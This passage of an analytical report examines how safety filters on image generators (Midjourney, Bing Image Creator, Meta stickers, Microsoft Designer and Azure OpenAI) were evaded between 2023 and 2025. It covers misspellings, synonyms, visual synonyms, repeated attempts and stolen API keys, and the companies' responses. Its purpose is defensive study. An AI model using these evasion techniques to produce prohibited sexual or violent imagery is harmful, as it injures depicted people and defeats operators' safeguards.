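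David Holz, Midjourney's founder, said that the bans on anatomical words were a temporary measure against violent and sexualised pictures while the company improved its technology. Moderators watched how people used words and what pictures resulted, and changed the list from time to time. This suggests that Midjourney banned "placenta" because of the pictures it produced, not because anyone considered the word offensive. The approach resembles OpenAI's idea of judging prompts by the pictures they lead to, but a word list has to treat every use of a word the same way.

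Users could also easily evade the list by accident. When Midjourney refused a medical phrase in its American spelling, Rockwell tried the British spelling, and the service accepted it. The pictures included nudity and injuries unrelated to medical treatment. Nathan repeated the request and got worse results, including a picture of a naked, screaming woman with a slash on her throat. Midjourney's rules forbade such pictures, so these were bypasses, even though the phrase described an ordinary medical appointment. The filter could not predict that the model would add the violence.

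Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that locking down prompts produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". He thought companies did it because it was cheapest and quickest. He recommended correcting the training data instead, for example by removing sexualised pictures or balancing those of men and women.

OpenAI found that filtering DALL·E 2's training data made the model draw women less often, possibly because the filters flagged pictures of women as sexual more readily than pictures of men. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent training pictures and added narrower ones for particularly important types, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against drawing women, but it left more for the filters on requests and finished pictures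 to catch.

The Intercept also described a Midjourney user's picture of a breakfast plate with an embryo in the yolk of a fried egg, labelled as a meal from Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health care provider. The user relied on metaphor and did not refer directly to abortion. Midjourney's rules provided no way to remove the picture from public view, so this was a complaint about the policy, not a bypass. Still, the case shows that a picture's message may be hard to infer from the individual words of the request.

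Until then, human reviewers had checked Midjourney's output after a first automated pass. Holz told The Intercept in April 2023 that he was testing algorithms to replace them, which would be "much smarter" and would not depend on banned words. In May, Midjourney replaced its banned-word system with automated judgement of the whole prompt. Such a system can distinguish a placenta in a textbook from one in a horror scene, but it is harder for outsiders to examine because it has no list of banned words to publish. Midjourney had published the words it banned automatically on its community guidelines page, where anyone could read them and object.

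Restrictions on particular people continued after the change. Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics* reported that the company later began blocking pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

### Cartoon characters in Bing Image Creator

Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator in March 2023 and switched it to DALL·E 3 about a week before Bellingcat published *The Folly of DALL-E* on 6 October 2023. Users soon made pictures of SpongeBob, Mickey Mouse and the Nintendo character Kirby flying airliners towards the World Trade Center. The news site 404 Media reported on the pictures on 4 October. The site said in its podcast episode *SpongeBob, AI, and a Crisis Among Ticket Resellers* that Microsoft's own policies should have made them impossible.

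Those policies prohibited violence, terrorism and hate speech, according to Mezha.Media (2023), and the service refused prompts that contained "World Trade Center", "Twin Towers" or "9/11". Kotaku Australia (2023) reported that the word "terrorism" was also blocked. Users got around the blocked words by describing what the picture should contain without naming the attack.

A simplified example shows why no list of single words could have solved this. Suppose a prompt can mention a cartoon character, a cockpit and a city skyline. Any two of them make a harmless picture. The character in a cockpit could come from a children's book, the cockpit above a skyline from an airline advertisement, and the character in front of a skyline from a tourist poster. Only the combination of all three recalls the attack. Blocking any one term would prevent the offensive picture, but also two of the three harmless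 ones.

An operator could instead refuse requests that combine all three. But if users can describe each element in ten ways, they can describe the same scene in 1,000 ways (10 × 10 × 10), and the operator would have to foresee all of them. The operator would also have to do this for many other offensive scenes.

A filter that checked the finished picture might not have caught these scenes either, because it would have to recognise the historical reference as well as the objects. The scenes need not show blood, nudity or even a crash, and a viewer who had never heard of the 2001 attacks might see only a cartoon character flying over a city.

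Writers at The Verge could initially make similar pictures, including one of Nintendo's Mario, according to a summary of their report in the forum thread *I feel like 911 jokes should be fair game by now…*. Microsoft would not describe its guardrails to them or say whether it had recently blocked content related to the towers. OnMSFT, citing other reports, wrote that the company had blocked specific prompts.

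Within about a week, users were complaining that the service had become too strict. PetaPixel's *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of ‘Microsoft’s Censorship’* (2023) collected comments from people who said they could no longer make inoffensive pictures. In *Bing image creator every prompt blocked* (2023), a post on Microsoft's support forum, a user reported being unable to generate an orange with the inside of a watermelon. The user said that after a single refusal every prompt had failed, including ones that had worked before, so the cause may have been an account restriction or a technical fault. Complaints like these are evidence of over-blocking, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it happened.

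Bellingcat found that people were using the same service for organised propaganda. A guide to making racist pictures with Image Creator spread on the message boards 4chan and 8kun, and 254 posts on 4chan's politics board had mentioned the tool's address since 1 October. One of the pictures showed an Orthodox man carrying out the 9/11 attacks, and another was about vaccination at gunpoint. The post count measures interest in the tool, not how many pictures people made or how often the filter stopped them, but it does show that the weakness mattered beyond jokes about cartoon characters. A picture can accuse a whole group of a crime by showing one recognisable member committing it, and the request need not include a slur.

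Microsoft continued to add and remove blocked words. People had been making fake film posters with Disney and Pixar logos since at least May 2023, and in October pictures that presented Hitler and the Holocaust as the subject of a Pixar film spread widely. Bing then briefly refused any prompt containing "Disney", which 404 Media called "keyword whack-a-mole". Blocking that word also blocks innocent requests about the company, but may not stop a prompt that names only a character.

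404 Media also found that Bing refused requests for Julius Caesar and Marcus Aurelius but accepted Caligula, Nero and Commodus, whose histories are far more violent. It refused Hitler and Stalin but allowed Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler. The request for Nero produced an anime character with a similar name from a mobile game, so even a proper name, which is easy to put on a word list, does not determine whom the model will draw.

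### Meta's stickers and misspelled words

Meta released AI-generated stickers for Facebook Messenger at almost the same time. Users typed a word or phrase, and Meta's image model, Emu, made several stickers to choose from. *Generative AI image creators further complicate online content moderation and copyright* (Edwards, 2023) reported on 4 October that users were abusing the feature less than a week after Meta announced it. One user made stickers of child soldiers, Nintendo characters with guns and a nude Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, according to The Verge's *Facebook’s new AI-generated stickers are lewd, rude, and occasionally nude* (2023).

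Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies at Curtin University in Australia, tested the filter more directly. The sticker tool refused a plain request for a child with a gun and warned him that it broke Meta's Community Guidelines. Gizmodo, which reported his tests, found that the tool blocked certain phrases but accepted synonyms. This is better evidence of a bypass than most of the stickers that circulated online, because the refusal shows that Meta meant to block the content. For many of the others, such as one of the children's television character Elmo with a knife, it is less clear which rule they broke.

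Users could reportedly also evade filters by misspelling restricted words. Creative Bloq reproduced a user's 4 October post claiming that such typos would "eventually" produce the prohibited content. nft now's *Meta’s AI-Generated Stickers Spark Controversy* likewise reported that typos and alternative descriptions got past Meta's controls. Neither report gives a success rate, and "eventually" suggests that some attempts failed.

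The claim is plausible because a simple blocklist and an image model handle unfamiliar spellings differently. The blocklist matches exact strings, so a word with one wrong letter passes unless someone has listed that spelling too. A text encoder typically splits the word into smaller pieces. It was trained on huge numbers of captions, many with mistakes in them, so a misspelled word can still have an embedding close to that of the correct one. The image model may then act on a request that the filter missed. Misspelled celebrity names caused a more serious problem for Microsoft a few months later.

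An operator can partly fix this by correcting a prompt's spelling before checking it against the list, or by blocking words that closely resemble a listed one. But looser matching also blocks more innocent words. DALL·E 2's apparent trouble with Pissarro suggests that a filter can easily mistake part of a harmless name for something vulgar. Correcting the spelling also wouldn't catch synonyms, since they aren't misspelled.

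Some requests needed no evasion. nft now reported that simply typing "World Trade Center" produced problematic stickers. Microsoft refused that phrase at the time, but a blanket refusal also prevents respectful pictures of the buildings. Whether to allow the name is a policy choice, but the stickers' content depended on what Emu had learned to associate with it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that tracks reported harms from AI, classified the two episodes differently in entries on individual news reports. One entry in *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023) classes Microsoft's case as a hazard because no direct harm had been reported. An entry in *Meta's AI Sticker Tool Generates Offensive and Inappropriate Content Across Platforms* (2023) classes Meta's case as an incident because people had shared the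 inappropriate pictures widely. Pictures of Mickey Mouse in the cockpit had also spread on social media, so the labels are a poor guide to which filter failed more seriously.

### Violent pictures from Microsoft's tool

On 29 December 2023, The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023) reported much more graphic results from Image Creator, including pictures of people with slashed throats. Joe Biden and Donald Trump were among those depicted. The tool was then available in Bing and in Windows' Paint program. It also produced graphic violence against women, members of minorities and celebrities when users phrased a request in a certain way, according to the summary in Best of AI's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023). Microsoft's guidelines restricted violent imagery and pictures of real people, so the pictures of the two politicians broke both rules.

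These pictures point to a different failure from the cartoon scenes in October, because a viewer needs no knowledge of history to see that a picture of a cut throat is violent. Clever wording may explain why the prompt filter allowed the request, but not why the finished picture reached the user. Either Microsoft had no output filter for this kind of injury, which would have been a coverage gap, or it had one that missed the picture. OpenAI built output filters for DALL·E 3, but Microsoft may have run different checks in its own service, so OpenAI's filters don't show which explanation is right.

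According to Best of AI's summary of the article, users and journalists had tried to alert Microsoft to the problem, but the company was slow to respond and largely blamed people for misusing the tool. Users were responsible for the pictures they requested, but a company installs such a filter partly because it expects some users to ask for forbidden things. Their bad intent does not excuse a delay in fixing the filter after someone has reported a kind of request that gets past it.

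### Harmless things that look forbidden

Researchers were still working on visual synonyms in 2026. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a defence against them and examines the risk that a stronger filter will damage pictures of harmless things that resemble forbidden ones, such as skin-coloured clothing or red liquids. The researchers had ChatGPT write ten harmless prompts, five resembling violence and five resembling nudity, and compared their method with earlier defences.

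Some of the earlier defences removed or distorted the harmless objects, so skin-coloured fabric could disappear as if it were nudity. Many others left the harmless pictures almost unchanged, but largely because they failed to stop visual synonyms. A low over-blocking rate is therefore no evidence that a filter can distinguish a sauce stain from a wound, since it may not respond to either. The new method preserved the meaning of the harmless prompts better than the defences it was compared with, but ten prompts are too few to predict how often it would make mistakes in a public service.

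## January–March 2024: Microsoft Designer and the celebrity deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of Taylor Swift spread across X, formerly Twitter, less than four weeks after The Washington Post reported on violent pictures from Microsoft's image tool. Journalists traced the deepfakes to online groups whose members used Microsoft Designer, a free tool that ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Microsoft prohibited such pictures, and within days it had blocked the methods that journalists described. Microsoft did not confirm that Designer had made the pictures on X, and the public evidence does not prove it.

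### From 4chan to X

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that users of the message board 4chan had for weeks held daily competitions to find wording that would get sexual pictures of famous women past the filters of popular image generators, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) adds that one thread listed DALL·E, Designer and Bing Image Creator as targets. Participants praised each other's results and asked for the prompts behind them. One complained that a prompt had produced a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of a nude.

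Graphika dated the thread's first sexually explicit AI picture of Swift to 6 January 2024. Ben Decker, founder of the threat intelligence group Memetica, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that one of the pictures that later went viral was online by that date. According to Graphika, the pictures reached the messaging app Telegram on 17 January and X a day later. They gained wide attention only on 24 January.

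The next day, 404 Media reported that it had seen the same pictures in a Telegram group dedicated to abusive images of women a day before they spread widely on X. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes the passage. Graphika dates their appearance on Telegram about six days earlier, perhaps because members posted them more than once.

X suspended the account behind the most widely seen post and blocked searches for Swift's name for several days, restoring them on 29 January. Reporters at The Verge found that a slight misspelling still brought up the pictures, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Taylor Swift deepfakes could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (2024). Like a simple blocklist in an image generator, the search block stopped only people who typed the name correctly. It also hindered Swift's fans, who had been posting positive pictures of her to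 crowd out the fakes, as AP News' *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media* (2024) described.

### 27 million or 45 million views

The best-known figure comes from The Verge, which reported that one post had more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in about 17 hours. NBC New York reported over 27 million views and more than 260,000 likes in 19 hours, before X suspended the account. Thalen's *Explicit AI images of Taylor Swift got 22 million views* gave the lowest of these figures, and The Guardian put the views of one image at 47 million.

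Timing alone cannot explain the difference, because a post's view count only rises and NBC reported fewer views over a longer period. The two outlets may have counted different posts, or one of them may have had the duration wrong. The figures may overlap, so they should not be added together.

Many later reports repeated the figure of 45 million views, but they don't independently confirm it. Bloomberg and Columbia Journalism Review both credited The Verge. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 632* gives the same number for the images as a group, although The Verge reported it for a single post. All the counts put the pictures' views in the tens of millions. These counts don't measure how often Designer's filters failed, since people can copy one picture without limit.

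### The evidence that Designer was involved

404 Media first reported that at least one of the tools the Telegram group used was a free Microsoft image generator, and its own summary says the group "sometimes" used Microsoft's tools. A follow-up, *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, said the viral pictures came from 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Designer to make pictures of celebrities. Its headline makes the stronger claim that the loophole created the pictures. Other outlets dropped 404 Media's qualification, and Platformer wrote that Designer had created the images.

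404 Media also tested the tool after Microsoft made its changes and confirmed that the methods people had been using no longer worked, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*. This is good evidence that Microsoft closed particular weaknesses, but it cannot show which program made a particular picture weeks earlier.

Microsoft said that it could not reproduce the pictures with its tools, that its filters for explicit content had been running, and that it had so far found no evidence that anyone had bypassed them. It described the stronger text filtering as a precaution. DT Next reported that Microsoft had investigated and could not confirm whether the pictures on X were made with Designer.

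Microsoft's failure to reproduce the images is weak evidence in its favour. An image model starts from random noise, so even the right prompt may give a different picture on each attempt. Platformer reported that Microsoft had blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story gaining traction, and Microsoft did not say whether its investigators ran their tests before or after that. A prompt that had worked in early January could have failed because the company had already fixed the filter.

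OpenAI told The New York Times that people had not used its tools to make the explicit pictures of Swift. The pictures could still have come from Designer if OpenAI meant only its own products, such as ChatGPT and the DALL·E API, because Microsoft ran the same image model in a separate service with its own checks.

The other evidence does not establish that Designer made the pictures. NBC New York reported a watermark from an old website that publishes fake nudes of celebrities, and The New York Times cited a Daily Mail report that such a site had posted the Swift pictures on 15 January. These reports suggest where the pictures were shared, but anyone can add a watermark to a finished picture, whichever generator made it. Reality Defender, which makes software for detecting AI pictures, judged it highly likely that the images were AI-generated, but many generators could have made them. The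 4chan thread named three products, at least two of them Microsoft's.

There is strong evidence that people used Designer to make sexual pictures of celebrities, but much weaker evidence that Designer made the pictures of Swift that went viral. A match between a viral picture and one stored in Designer's records would confirm that Designer made it, but only Microsoft could have looked for a match, and its statements do not mention one.

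### Altered names

VentureBeat, citing 404 Media, wrote that people had been able to get past Designer's restrictions by slightly misspelling a celebrity's name. As with the misspelled words in Meta's stickers, the altered name avoided an exact match, but the image model could still draw the right person. The model probably recognises very famous people most easily, because their names appear in so many training captions, including some that misspell them.

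Adding each altered spelling to the list is slow. A ten-letter name has more than 500 misspellings with a single wrong, missing or extra letter, and more than 100,000 others with two such errors. Most of them would never occur to anyone, but an operator who adds only the spellings it has already seen will block each one only after someone has used it.

A better method uses edit distance, the number of letters a user would have to change, add or remove to turn one string into the other. If the filter refuses everything within a distance of one, a single entry covers all 500 strings. But if the list included a hypothetical singer called Dana Marsh, the filter would also refuse requests about Dan Marsh and Diana Marsh, who might be the user's relatives. A distance of two would catch more altered names but also refuse more innocent ones.

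An embedding-based filter could catch some misspelled names by comparing the prompt's embedding with that of the celebrity's name. A misspelling matters only if the image model still generates the celebrity from it, and the embedding of such a misspelling should stay close to that of the correct name. However, if the filter used one embedding for the whole prompt, it would be as vulnerable to unrelated detail as Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

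Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures whom the prompt had not named, so even a perfect check on names would not have stopped every picture of a celebrity. To catch these pictures, an operator has to examine the face in the finished image, and deciding whether a face belongs to a real person is harder than recognising nudity.

### Sexual pictures without sexual terms

In the other method that 404 Media described, users avoided sexual terms and described a scene in ordinary words, from which the model produced a sexual image. OpenAI had publicly warned about such visual synonyms in 2022 and again in October 2023, before anyone used them against Swift.

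This kind of wording is harder to block than an altered name, which stays close to one correct spelling. As with the cartoon scenes in Bing Image Creator, users could describe the same picture in too many ways to list, often with words that are also needed for innocent requests.

A classifier or language model that reads the whole prompt can do better. But DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures of women even from innocent prompts, so classifying prompts accurately would not always have prevented such images.

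The name check and the check for sexual terms could each block a request for a sexual picture of a celebrity. Participants in the 4chan competitions looked for wording that defeated whatever checks were in place and shared what they found, so a single request could get past both. Such requests would therefore succeed far more often than if the checks' errors were unrelated. In that case, if each check missed one request in ten, only one in a hundred would pass both.

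### What follows about the output filter

Microsoft did not explain how Designer checked finished pictures, so any conclusion about its output filter is an inference. As with the violent pictures of December 2023, the wording of a request can explain why the prompt filter allowed it, but not why the finished picture reached the user. An output filter that recognised nudity or sexual acts would have been enough, even if it could not recognise Swift, because Microsoft's code of conduct prohibited using its tools to make any adult content.

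If Designer made the explicit pictures, either its output check did not cover such content or the check missed them. Microsoft said its explicit-content filters were running, which makes a miss more likely, but it did not say whether they examined requests, pictures or both. If the check did miss the pictures, the statement that nobody had bypassed the filters could be true in a narrow sense, because a filter can run normally and still misclassify a picture, but the result would still be a bypass by the definition used here.

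Designer may also have made only milder pictures. VentureBeat quotes 404 Media as describing "sexually suggestive" results, which might fall below a filter's threshold for explicit content. Someone could then have made such a picture explicit with another tool, and NBC New York noted that some AI tools "undress" the person in an existing image. If the viral pictures came from a different generator, they are not evidence about Designer's output filter.

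Repeated attempts can also defeat a good filter. Suppose an output filter catches 95% of forbidden pictures, and someone gets 20 such pictures past the prompt filter. If the filter's errors are independent, the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. If the filter catches 99%, that chance falls to about 18% for 20 pictures, but it is about 63% for 100. A group that competes every day can easily make that many attempts, and it needs only one success to put a forbidden picture on social media.

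Account enforcement could have helped here. Microsoft told 404 Media on 26 January that users who repeatedly tried to break its rules might lose access, and that it used operational monitoring and abuse detection. An operator that notices a burst of near misses from one account can stop the next attempt without having to predict its wording. Microsoft did not say how many accounts, if any, it had closed.

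### Shane Jones's earlier warning

On 30 January, Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, made public that he had reported a vulnerability in DALL·E 3 almost two months earlier. He had tested the model on his own initiative and said the vulnerability let him bypass some of its safeguards and create violent, disturbing images. *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024) contains his letters and their attachments.

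Jones reported the weakness to his superiors on 1 December 2023, and they told him to file it in Microsoft's internal system for security incidents as well. According to a statement Jones gave GeekWire, the security team closed the case the same day, explaining that it watched for cyber threats to Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts and suggesting that he contact OpenAI. Making an image generator draw something forbidden doesn't require breaking into anyone's account, so a team looking for intruders had no obvious reason to keep the case open.

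Jones submitted the details through OpenAI's website on 9 December. Having heard nothing, he published an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn on 14 December, asking the company to suspend DALL·E 3. He told Microsoft about the letter. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted it deleted immediately and would send an explanation. Jones deleted the letter and, by his account, never received the explanation.

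After the Swift pictures spread, Jones wrote to two US senators, a member of the House of Representatives and Washington state's attorney general. He called the pictures an example of the abuse he had been concerned about, and said that Microsoft had known of the vulnerabilities. He did not claim that the people on Telegram had used the same technique.

Microsoft and OpenAI both disputed Jones's account of the weakness. Microsoft said it had investigated and confirmed that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. OpenAI also said the technique did not bypass its safety systems, and that it had investigated as soon as it received the report. It said its protections included refusing requests that named public figures and filtering every generated picture before the user saw it. Microsoft added that it had recommended its internal channels to Jones. He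 replied that he had used them, and that nobody from the company had yet contacted him to discuss his concerns.

Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because neither Jones's letters nor the companies' replies describe the technique. The two sides may also have meant different things. Jones claimed to have got past "some" of the safeguards, which could be true even if later checks would have stopped the worst pictures. The companies may have judged his violent results to be within their rules, or tested the technique after the filters had changed. His detailed, dated account is good evidence about how Microsoft handled the report, but weaker evidence about the vulnerability itself.

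### The wider complaints of February and March

Jones kept testing and came to think the problem was much larger than one vulnerability. On 14 February he published an internal post asking Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer, the DALL·E 3 image generator offered with its Copilot chatbot. The post had more than 70,000 views by his count. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Fortune (2024) reported that the FTC confirmed receiving the letter but declined further comment.

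In most of the new examples, the user had not tried to evade the filters. A plain request for a car accident sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman in underwear beside the car. Requests containing "pro choice" produced pictures that Jones called alarming. The tool also drew photorealistic teenagers with assault rifles when asked. Jones sent the board a link to more than 200 such pictures. Windows Central reported that the broadcaster CNBC had generated similar ones.

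These examples show different weaknesses. Nothing in the request suggested the woman beside the car, so the model added her in error and the output filter failed to block the image. The teenagers with rifles matched the user's request. This was a coverage gap if Microsoft's filters were never meant to detect such scenes, but a bypass if its rules already prohibited them. Some of Jones's other complaints, such as political bias and the misuse of trademarks, were about what Microsoft should allow as much as how well it enforced its rules.

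He also wrote in his February post that Copilot Designer was fairly good at detecting pictures with widespread gun violence and blood. This suggests that Microsoft checked finished pictures by then, although the evidence is one engineer's impression rather than a measurement. It is unclear from the post whether the same check was running in December 2023, when The Washington Post obtained pictures of slashed throats.

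Jones thought the "core issue" lay in OpenAI's model but said people who made pictures through ChatGPT did not get the same results, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. If he was right, the checks around the model made a substantial difference, and OpenAI's tests of its own product could not show whether Microsoft's was safe.

Jones also criticised how Microsoft recorded failures. He said that reports to its Office of Responsible AI went to an email address that forwarded them to five employees, and that senders received no tracking number. He also said a senior leader responsible for Copilot Designer had told him that the office did not pass reports about the product to the leader's team. If his account is accurate, the people who could fix the filter might never have learned that it had failed. Microsoft said it had robust reporting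 channels.

### The terms Microsoft blocked in March

By 8 March, two days after the letters, Copilot was refusing prompts containing "pro choice", "pro life" or "four twenty", slang for cannabis. It also refused requests for images of children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, citing its ethical principles and Microsoft's policies. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) attributes these findings to CNBC. CNBC could still generate images of violent car crashes and images that raised copyright concerns.

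Blocked users now saw a notice that further violations could lead to automatic suspension. The notice, which IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reproduces, also invited people to report mistaken refusals. Neowin reported that Microsoft told CNBC it was continuously monitoring its service and adding controls. GZERO Media described the blocks as part of an ongoing cycle.

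The March changes suited some of the failures better than others. A request for teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles openly describes the unwanted picture, so refusing it addresses the problem directly. But "pro choice" and "pro life" are the ordinary names of two political positions, and someone might want either phrase on a campaign poster or a diagram for a politics lesson. Blocking both phrases treats the two sides equally but refuses harmless requests from each, as Midjourney had done by blocking "abortion" a year earlier. It also leaves the model's associations unchanged, so a different phrase on the same subject may still produce the same pictures.

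The car crashes show the limit most clearly. If Microsoft had blocked every reference to a car accident, it would have refused people who wanted an illustration for a road safety campaign or an insurance article. The problem was what the model sometimes added to an acceptable request. Only changing the model or checking each finished picture could separate the good results from the bad ones.

### What a longer blocklist can close

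A longer blocklist can quickly block a known bypass for everyone who uses a hosted service. Microsoft appears to have done this in January, when the methods 404 Media described stopped working within days. Looser matching could also catch many altered names that nobody had tried yet. This makes casual abuse harder and prevents people from simply copying a prompt that worked for someone else.

But 404 Media retested only the methods it already knew about. A filter could block all of those and still allow most new descriptions of the same scene, so the test does not show what share of prohibited requests the filter blocks. Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, told Bloomberg that the 4chan participants saw each new restriction as another obstacle to "defeat". They were still requesting pictures of Swift on 30 January, after Microsoft had strengthened its filters.

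A list of famous names also protects mainly famous people. VentureBeat reported this objection from Neil Turkewitz, a former executive of the American record industry's trade association. Microsoft could list thousands of singers and actors, but it could not list every private person without refusing nearly every name. An output filter that detects sexual content protects private people as well as celebrities, because it does not have to identify the person in the image.

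Jones had asked Microsoft to take the generator offline until it was safe. He pointed out that Google had suspended its Gemini chatbot's generation of images of people in February 2024 after it produced offensive images. Suspending a generator stops every bypass, including undiscovered ones, but it also denies the feature to people who use it properly. If Microsoft would not go that far, Jones wanted it to warn users prominently and change the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". These measures would have alerted parents not to rely on the filter, but would not have improved it.

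People could also move to other tools. Columbia Journalism Review noted that the Telegram channel continued to share pictures of real people made with other generators after Microsoft's changes. During the 2026 Winter Olympics, Graphika found 4chan users making sexual pictures of female athletes with unmoderated models on their own computers, where changes to Designer's blocklist could have no effect. They used small downloadable files that adapt a model to a particular subject. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of such pictures on 4chan, describes how open-source tools helped widen the targets from celebrities to ordinary people.

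## 2024–2025: Stolen access to Microsoft's image service

Microsoft tightened Designer's filters in early 2024. That July, it found that someone was using a stolen access code to make sexualised pictures of celebrities with DALL·E. The code belonged to a customer of the service through which Microsoft rents OpenAI's models to businesses. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December and later named four of them. It says they belonged to a network, which it calls Storm-2139, that stole customers' credentials and sold access to others. Almost everything known about the case comes from Microsoft, and its claims remain allegations.

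### Copied keys and resold access

Businesses connect their own software to the service, Azure OpenAI, through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Each request usually includes an API key, which Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes as a random string of 52 letters and numbers. Nobody could realistically guess a key, but anyone with a copy can send requests that appear to come from the customer, and the customer pays for them.

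Programmers sometimes expose a key by leaving it in code they publish. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada wrote for Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit that the group had collected exposed credentials from public websites. Microsoft is more cautious in the amended complaint, saying it does not know exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys but alleging systematic theft from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

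The case began on a Friday afternoon and at first seemed limited to one customer. Phillip Misner, who leads Microsoft's AI incident response team, and his colleagues had the stolen key revoked. They soon saw more keys on an anonymous message board and expanded the case into a company-wide security response.

According to the complaint, the defendants wrote software that sent image requests with the stolen keys, so that people could use DALL·E without programming skills or an Azure account. Microsoft's February 2025 post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators who developed the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the pictures. The providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. Security journalists call this kind of theft "LLMjacking", as in Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139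 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*. The name refers to large language models (LLMs), which such thefts usually involve, although this case concerns pictures.

### The pictures and the people accused

Microsoft alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. The company left the pictures, the prompts and the celebrities' names out of its court filings to avoid spreading the material further. As a result, outsiders cannot check how explicit the pictures were or how many broke Microsoft's rules.

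Microsoft filed its original complaint under seal on 19 December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The court made the filings public on 10 January 2025. The ten defendants appeared only as "Does", the placeholder name American courts use for unidentified people.

On 27 February, Microsoft filed the amended complaint, which named Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. The complaint accused all four of supplying tools or access. Microsoft said it had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois but kept the right to sue again.

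The amended complaint lists seven other people as users of the tools. It accuses four of them of making harmful content, including intimate images of celebrities. The other three allegedly used the service without permission but did not appear to make anything that broke its rules. A feature Microsoft published in May 2025 says the complaint accuses ten people of using the tools to make forbidden images, but the complaint does not support that figure.

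### What Azure checked

The complaint describes Azure's filters in more detail than Microsoft had given for Designer. By default, Azure OpenAI runs both the prompt and the result through classifiers that rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each at one of four severity levels. It also uses blocklists and rewrites every DALL·E prompt, partly to prevent pictures of public figures.

Microsoft says that users reworked refused prompts and shared the ones that worked until they obtained pictures that the filters should have blocked. It also says that Azure had an output filter for sexual content and that people obtained sexually explicit pictures from the service. If this account is right, the check on finished pictures failed as well as the check on requests. That conclusion was uncertain for the Taylor Swift deepfakes because Microsoft never explained how Designer checked its output.

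These failures still do not show the filters' recall. Microsoft reports thousands of malicious prompts and thousands of harmful images, without exact counts, and does not say how many forbidden images the filters stopped. A poor filter could miss thousands of images, but so could a fairly good one given an enormous number of attempts.

### Why better matching would not have been enough

In the earlier cases, people generally used their own accounts on the image generator's official website or app, and their requests succeeded because the filters did not recognise certain words or pictures. The Storm-2139 allegations also involve weak controls on who could access the service and through which software.

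Stolen access was a separate problem from filter failure. The three users who apparently broke no content rules could have made their pictures even if the filter had caught every prohibited image, and the customers whose keys they used would still have paid for them. Under the definition used here, those pictures are not bypasses, even if the users' access was illegal.

Real filters miss some forbidden pictures, and stolen keys give people more chances to get one through. In the earlier example of a filter that catches 99% of forbidden pictures, 20 attempts had about an 18% chance of getting at least one through. If Microsoft closed each account after 20 attempts, someone with stolen keys to ten accounts would get 200, and the chance would rise to 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The thief also spends the customers' money, so the price of each picture does little to discourage repeated attempts.

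Microsoft decides which customers are eligible for Azure OpenAI and requires them to limit what people can request and receive through their apps, and to watch for fraudulent users. But a key does not prove that a request comes from the approved company or its software, so someone with a stolen key can send requests directly to Azure and bypass any checks in the customer's app.

Customers can also apply to loosen Azure's content filters or turn off its abuse monitoring, for instance because they handle confidential data. Anyone using such a customer's key might get the same looser settings. Microsoft does not say whether this happened here. A more accurate classifier would not help if the operator had let a trusted customer turn it down.

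### Revoking and replacing keys

A revoked key immediately stops working for everyone who has a copy, including people the operator has never identified. The customer's own software also stops working until it gets a new one. In its complaint, Microsoft says it invalidated and replaced the affected customers' credentials, and that the abuse would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024. But it also alleges that the defendants kept using electronic communications to further the scheme until at least January 2025, so it is unclear when the activity ended.

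Microsoft expected the defendants to resume if they obtained more keys. A more lasting remedy is to make stolen credentials less useful. Microsoft advises customers to replace keys regularly and, for software in commercial use, to switch to Entra ID, its system for checking identities and permissions. If a leak is equally likely at any time, a stolen key works for an average of 45 days when the customer replaces keys every 90 days, and half a day when the customer replaces them daily.

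But Microsoft also says in the complaint that keys are the default method of authentication for most Azure services. Keys are convenient because a developer can paste one into a program and start sending requests. The customers who exposed their keys ignored sensible advice, but under the default, a leaked key alone was enough to use the service. Microsoft says it helped affected customers improve their security, but does not say that it changed the default.

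### Monitoring someone else's account

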